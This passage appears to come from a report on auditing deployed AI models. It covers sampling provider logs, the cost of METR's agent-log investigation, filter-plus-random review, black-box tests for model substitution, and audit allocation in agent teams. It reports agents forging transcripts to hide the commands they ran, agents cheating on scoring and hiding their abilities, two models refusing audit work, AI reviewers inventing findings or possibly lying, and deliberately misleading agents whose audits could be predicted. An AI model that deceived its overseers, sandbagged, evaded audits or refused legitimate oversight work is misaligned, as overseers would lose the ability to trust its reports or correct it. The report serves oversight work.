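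A reseller's users are harder to list because the provider knows only who holds the account. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 equally active users, and one of them breaks the rules in half of their requests. Only 0.05% of the reseller's traffic breaks the rules, so an auditor would need about 6,000 random records for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. Five random records from that user would be enough. A provider could require resellers to attach a stable code to each end user's requests, which would let auditors sample by user without learning anyone's name. One person may also spread requests over many accounts. Grouping accounts that share payment details would catch some of these cases.

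### What an auditor can monitor

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of deployed models. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already sells or runs the basic technology. The table covers those most useful to an auditor.

| What the auditor would learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which account sent a request | In use | The account may belong to a reseller |
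| How many tokens it used | In use | Says nothing about content |
| Which region handled it | In use | Shows the routing, not the actual chips |
| The model's written reasoning | In use | It may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and OpenAI provides only summaries |
| Hardware evidence of which model ran | 2–3 years | No provider offers it through its API |
| Cryptographic proof of which model ran | 5–10 years | Far too slow for the largest models |
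| Energy used per request | Speculative | No provider measures it for this purpose |

The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

"In use" also assumes that the provider cooperates and the user has modest resources. Ansari considers thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers, because the state can switch off the logging. A person who runs an open model on a home computer also leaves no provider log. The plans below therefore cover only traffic through commercial providers.

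Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests is closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that the law on it is unsettled. An auditor may have to screen records automatically and open only a few, to protect privacy as well as to limit cost.

### What METR's log investigation cost

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face, provides the best public evidence on the cost of reading agent logs. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board. They used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, excluding labor, though they used some of the credits to read the message board and run experiments.

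OpenAI also limited how fast the team could process tokens, at first to 40 million a minute and eventually to 400 million. An outside team's audit capacity can therefore depend on the host's servers as much as on the team's own staff.

METR calls the AI agents that did most of the reading "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. People checked only samples of the reviewers' analysis, which ran to over a thousand pages. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the AI reviewers.

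The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, and all the ones METR found were small tests of the technique.

The way the investigators chose transcripts is just as relevant to an audit plan. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for traces of the message board brought the total to about 1,300. To estimate what was still missing, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who relies on keyword searches could check them against a random sample from a separate record, which takes little effort.

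### Screening everything, then reviewing a few

Examining an agent run in detail costs $300, so an auditor can do this for only a small share of runs. The usual answer is to screen all runs with a much cheaper method, and providers already have filters for this. According to Ansari, OpenAI offers a free moderation service, and Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four kinds of harm. Counts of blocked requests aren't comparable between customers with different thresholds, so an auditor should run one filter with the same settings on everyone's traffic.

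In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well AI models find misbehaviour in agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task's scoring and about 80% of cases where an agent hid its abilities. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where nearly every case has to be caught. The transcripts came from benchmark tasks, so the error rates of a filter for customer misuse would have to be measured separately, using planted test cases.

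In an invented example that uses their 80% and 5%, a company has 100,000 agent runs a week, 100 of which contain a violation. Screening costs $0.20 a run, or $20,000 a week. A detailed review costs $300 and catches a violation 90% of the time. The weekly budget of $320,000 pays for screening every run and for 1,000 detailed reviews.

| Group | Runs | Violations | Chance that a run contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
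| Flagged | 5,075 | 80 | 1.6% |
| Not flagged | 94,925 | 20 | 0.02% |

Reviewing 1,000 flagged runs catches about 14 violations. Without screening, the whole budget would pay for 1,067 random reviews and catch about one.

To maximise the harm caught this week, the auditor again assigns each review to where it catches the most expected harm for its cost. Here that means reviewing flagged runs, which are 75 times as likely as unflagged runs to contain a violation. When violations are rare, this ratio is close to s(1 − a) ÷ [a(1 − s)], where s is the filter's catch rate and a is its false alarm rate. A random review of the unflagged runs would be better only if the violations there did over 75 times as much harm, which could happen if the most skilled attackers are also the best at avoiding the filter.

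### How many reviews to assign at random

The calculation so far covers only the kinds of violation the filter can recognise. Finding a new kind that it never flags requires reviewing unflagged runs at random, as it does with any AI reviewer.

Let U be the number of unflagged runs a week, m the number of those that the auditor reviews at random, and d the detection probability of a review. If a share u of the unflagged runs contain the new kind of violation, the auditor finds it after 1/(m·u·d) weeks on average. Until then it does U·u·h of harm a week, where h is the harm per violation. The total harm before discovery is therefore

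U·h ÷ (m·d).

The share u has cancelled out, because a rarer kind takes longer to find but does proportionately less harm each week.

If new kinds appear r times a week on average, they do r·U·h/(m·d) of harm a week. Each random review also gives up the harm g that reviewing a flagged run would have caught. The sum of the two losses is smallest when

m = √[r·U·h ÷ (d·g)].

In the example, g is 0.0142 violations per review. If a new kind appears once every 50 weeks and each violation causes one unit of harm, m is 386.

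| Random reviews | Reviews of flagged runs | Harm caught per week | Harm from new kinds per week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 14.2 | Grows without limit | |
| 100 | 900 | 12.8 | 21.1 | −8.3 |
| 386 | 614 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 400 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Over a third of the reviews go to random runs, even though flagged runs are 75 times as likely to contain a violation. The number of random reviews depends on a guess about r, and it assumes that a new kind of violation continues until a random review finds it and then stops. If customers' complaints would expose most new kinds within a week or two, far fewer random reviews are needed. A bad guess about r has a limited effect because m grows with the square root of r, so if new kinds appeared four times as often, m would only double.

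The filter's threshold matters more than the split between random and flagged reviews. With 5,075 flags and 1,000 reviews, most flags go unread, so the auditor would do better with a stricter filter. A setting that catches only 60% of violations but wrongly flags just 1% of harmless runs would produce 1,059 flags, of which 5.7% are real. The formula would then give 208 random reviews, and the other 792 would catch about 40 violations a week instead of nine. If the filter scores each run, the auditor can get a similar gain by first reading the runs with the highest scores, adjusted for harm.

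### Checking an API from outside

Some auditors can only send queries and read the answers. They can't see other customers' traffic, but they can test whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. A provider might save money by switching to a smaller or compressed model without telling anyone, and earlier safety tests would then have been run on a different model from the one customers are using.

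*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own computers. If both are the same model, the API's answers should fall evenly across the ranking of the copy's answers. Clustering at one end suggests a different model. The queries look like ordinary traffic, so a provider can't easily recognise the test and send the real model's answers. With a limited number of queries, the method detected more changes than earlier methods in tests that included compressed models, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution.

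An auditor without a copy of the model needs another reference. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It records the fingerprint from a chosen provider's endpoint and later compares other endpoints with it. The experiments cover 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, and relays that pass requests on to someone else's model. The method suits closed models, but if the reference endpoint was already serving the wrong model, the fingerprint will be wrong too.

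Honest providers also differ from each other, because they run the same model with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate these differences. The test met its false alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tried, which came from two model families. It could detect substitution of 10% with a few hundred requests, which cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing on a graphics chip. The 26 successes are encouraging but few. Even if the endpoints had been a random sample, the clean-sample formula shows that the test could still fail its criterion on up to 11% of honest endpoints.

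### How often to probe

Since a probe is so cheap, the main question is how long a silent change should go unnoticed. Suppose the auditor probes an endpoint every T weeks, and each probe detects a change with probability d. A change happens halfway between two probes on average, and each miss adds another T weeks, so the average delay is T(1/d − 1/2). If changes happen λ times a week, each does h of harm per week until someone notices, and a probe costs c, the total weekly cost is

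c/T + λ·h·T(1/d − 1/2).

This is lowest when

T = √{c ÷ [λ·h·(1/d − 1/2)]}.

The best interval between probes is about four and a half days for an endpoint that changes silently once every 25 weeks, if an undetected change does $100 of harm a week and each probe costs $1 and has a 0.9 probability of detecting the change.

False alarms can make the best interval between probes much longer. If 1% of probes raise a false alarm and each investigation costs $500, a probe costs $6 on average, including investigations, and the best interval rises to 11 days. Repeating the probe after an alarm, and investigating only if the second probe also raises one, brings the interval back to about four days if false alarms are independent. They may not be, because an honest provider with unusual settings could set off the alarm every time. The tolerance that Mei and colleagues built into their test is useful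 for this reason.

With many endpoints and a fixed number of probes, each endpoint's probe rate should be proportional to √(λ·h), adjusted for detection probability, where λ is how often the endpoint changes and h is the harm from an undetected change. An endpoint that changes four times as often as another, with the same harm, gets twice as many probes. Probing at a random moment within each interval keeps the timing unpredictable and, if probes always detect a change, raises the average detection delay only from 0.50 to 0.58 of an interval.

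### Choosing audit points inside a team of agents

When several agents work together, an error by one can spread into everything the others build on it. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of what to check as an allocation problem. It represents the agents' work as a graph in which each output is a point, with an arrow to any later output that uses it. An *audit point* is an output where an auditing model reads everything that led there since the previous audit points.

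Each output u gets a weight:

w(u) = (rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced u) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on u).

The exposure of an output v is the sum of the weights of v itself and every earlier output that can reach it without passing through an audit point. The objective is to minimise total exposure over all outputs. The method then works in rounds:

1. Update the graph and the weights.
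2. Add the audit point that lowers total exposure the most, recalculate, and repeat until the budget is used up.
3. During the next round, have the auditing model read the section of work that leads to each audit point.
4. If a section is unsafe, block it, undo the affected work and run it again. If it is safe, treat its output as trusted for the rest of the round.

In a chain of four outputs, each output uses the one before it, and the agents that produced them were all audited in the last round. The outputs have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and exposures of 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the total exposure is 30. Auditing the second output lowers this total to 16, compared with 18 for the first and 21 for the third. If the third agent had gone five rounds without an audit, its output would have a weight of 10, and auditing it would become the best choice.

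Auditing the fourth output does not lower the total, because no later work depends on it. With this objective alone, the method would never audit the final answer, so Wang and colleagues require that audit in the last round.

Audit points on a chain have diminishing returns, so the greedy rule's 63% guarantee holds. The guarantee fails when information can take two routes. For example, if one output feeds two others and both feed a fourth, auditing only one of the middle outputs leaves the other route open, so the full benefit requires auditing both.

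In the experiments, a fifth of the agents had instructions to mislead the rest. The table gives average results on AgentsNet, a set of coordination puzzles.

| Method | How it checks | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No audits | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack | No audits | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | Turns safety rules into programs | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | Audits each round | 0.714 | 48.4 |
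| BRA-Audit | Chosen audit points | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| TrinityGuard | Monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| PeerGuard | Agents inspect each other | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Multi-Agent Debate | Agents argue over the answer | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit brought the score back to about what it was without an attack. It used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than the debate method, but both of those scored somewhat higher. It also used twice as many tokens as a run with no attack and no audits.

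Auditing a random 40% of the candidate points raised accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 0.393 under attack to 0.820, while auditing the same share with BRA-Audit raised it to 0.860. On a research task, random placement raised the score from 0.377 to 0.821, and BRA-Audit raised it to 0.902. Random placement therefore achieved 91% and 85% of BRA-Audit's improvement on the two tasks while using nearly the same number of tokens. An auditor without a reliable graph of who used what would lose fairly little by choosing audit points at random.

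More auditing also meant more false alarms. On runs with no attack, the auditing model wrongly objected in about 5–6% of cases when it checked 40% of the candidates, and in 12–16% when it checked all of them. The misleading agents weren't trying to avoid the audits, but an agent that knew the graph and the audit history could predict the next audits, because the rule always picks the same points when both are the same.

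### The rule in *Minimal Oversight*

BRA-Audit takes no account of how reliable each agent has been. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, makes reliability the basis of the allocation. If σ is the share of an agent's outputs on some kind of task that are right before anyone corrects them, the allocation is proportional to

σ × √[σ(1 − σ)],

up to a cap for each kind of task. Azevedo calls this water-filling, though it has a different aim from the earlier method of that name, which equalised the gains from violating. The formula peaks at σ = 0.75. An agent that is right half the time gets 77% of the peak amount, and one that is right 99% of the time gets 30%.

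Azevedo defines the quantity that the formula allocates as the amount of work delegated to the AI under oversight, which is separate from the number of reviews. By that definition, an agent with a 99% success rate gets less than a third of the work given to one with a 75% rate, which seems backwards. The formula makes more sense as a guide to review effort, since reviewers rarely find errors in very reliable work. Even then, it leaves out how much harm an error could cause. If the 1% of tasks that fail could expose customers' data, the agent needs far more review than the formula suggests.

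The paper's test of whether there is enough review capacity is more useful. If a reviewer catches a share c of errors, then reaching a target quality p requires reviewing at least

(p − σ) ÷ [(1 − σ)c]

of the outputs. With a target of 80%, an agent that is right 55% of the time and a reviewer who catches 65% of errors, that is 85% of the outputs. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the formula gives 111%, so no allocation of reviews can reach the target. The company would need a better agent, a better reviewer or an easier task.

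Azevedo acknowledges several limits in the tests. They use simulations built on the theory's own assumptions, plus one reconstructed software workflow. The simulated agents don't adapt to review, the reviewer's catch rate never changes, and the main experiments include no comparison with strong alternatives such as bandit methods. These tests therefore don't establish that the rule works better than the simpler ones described earlier.

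The paper also recommends recording results both before and after correction, advice that doesn't depend on the formula. If an agent's success rate is 67% and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, the finished work is 90% right. If the agent's success rate then falls to 50%, the finished work is still 85% right. An auditor who reads only the finished work would see a fall of five points when the agent's success rate has fallen by 17.
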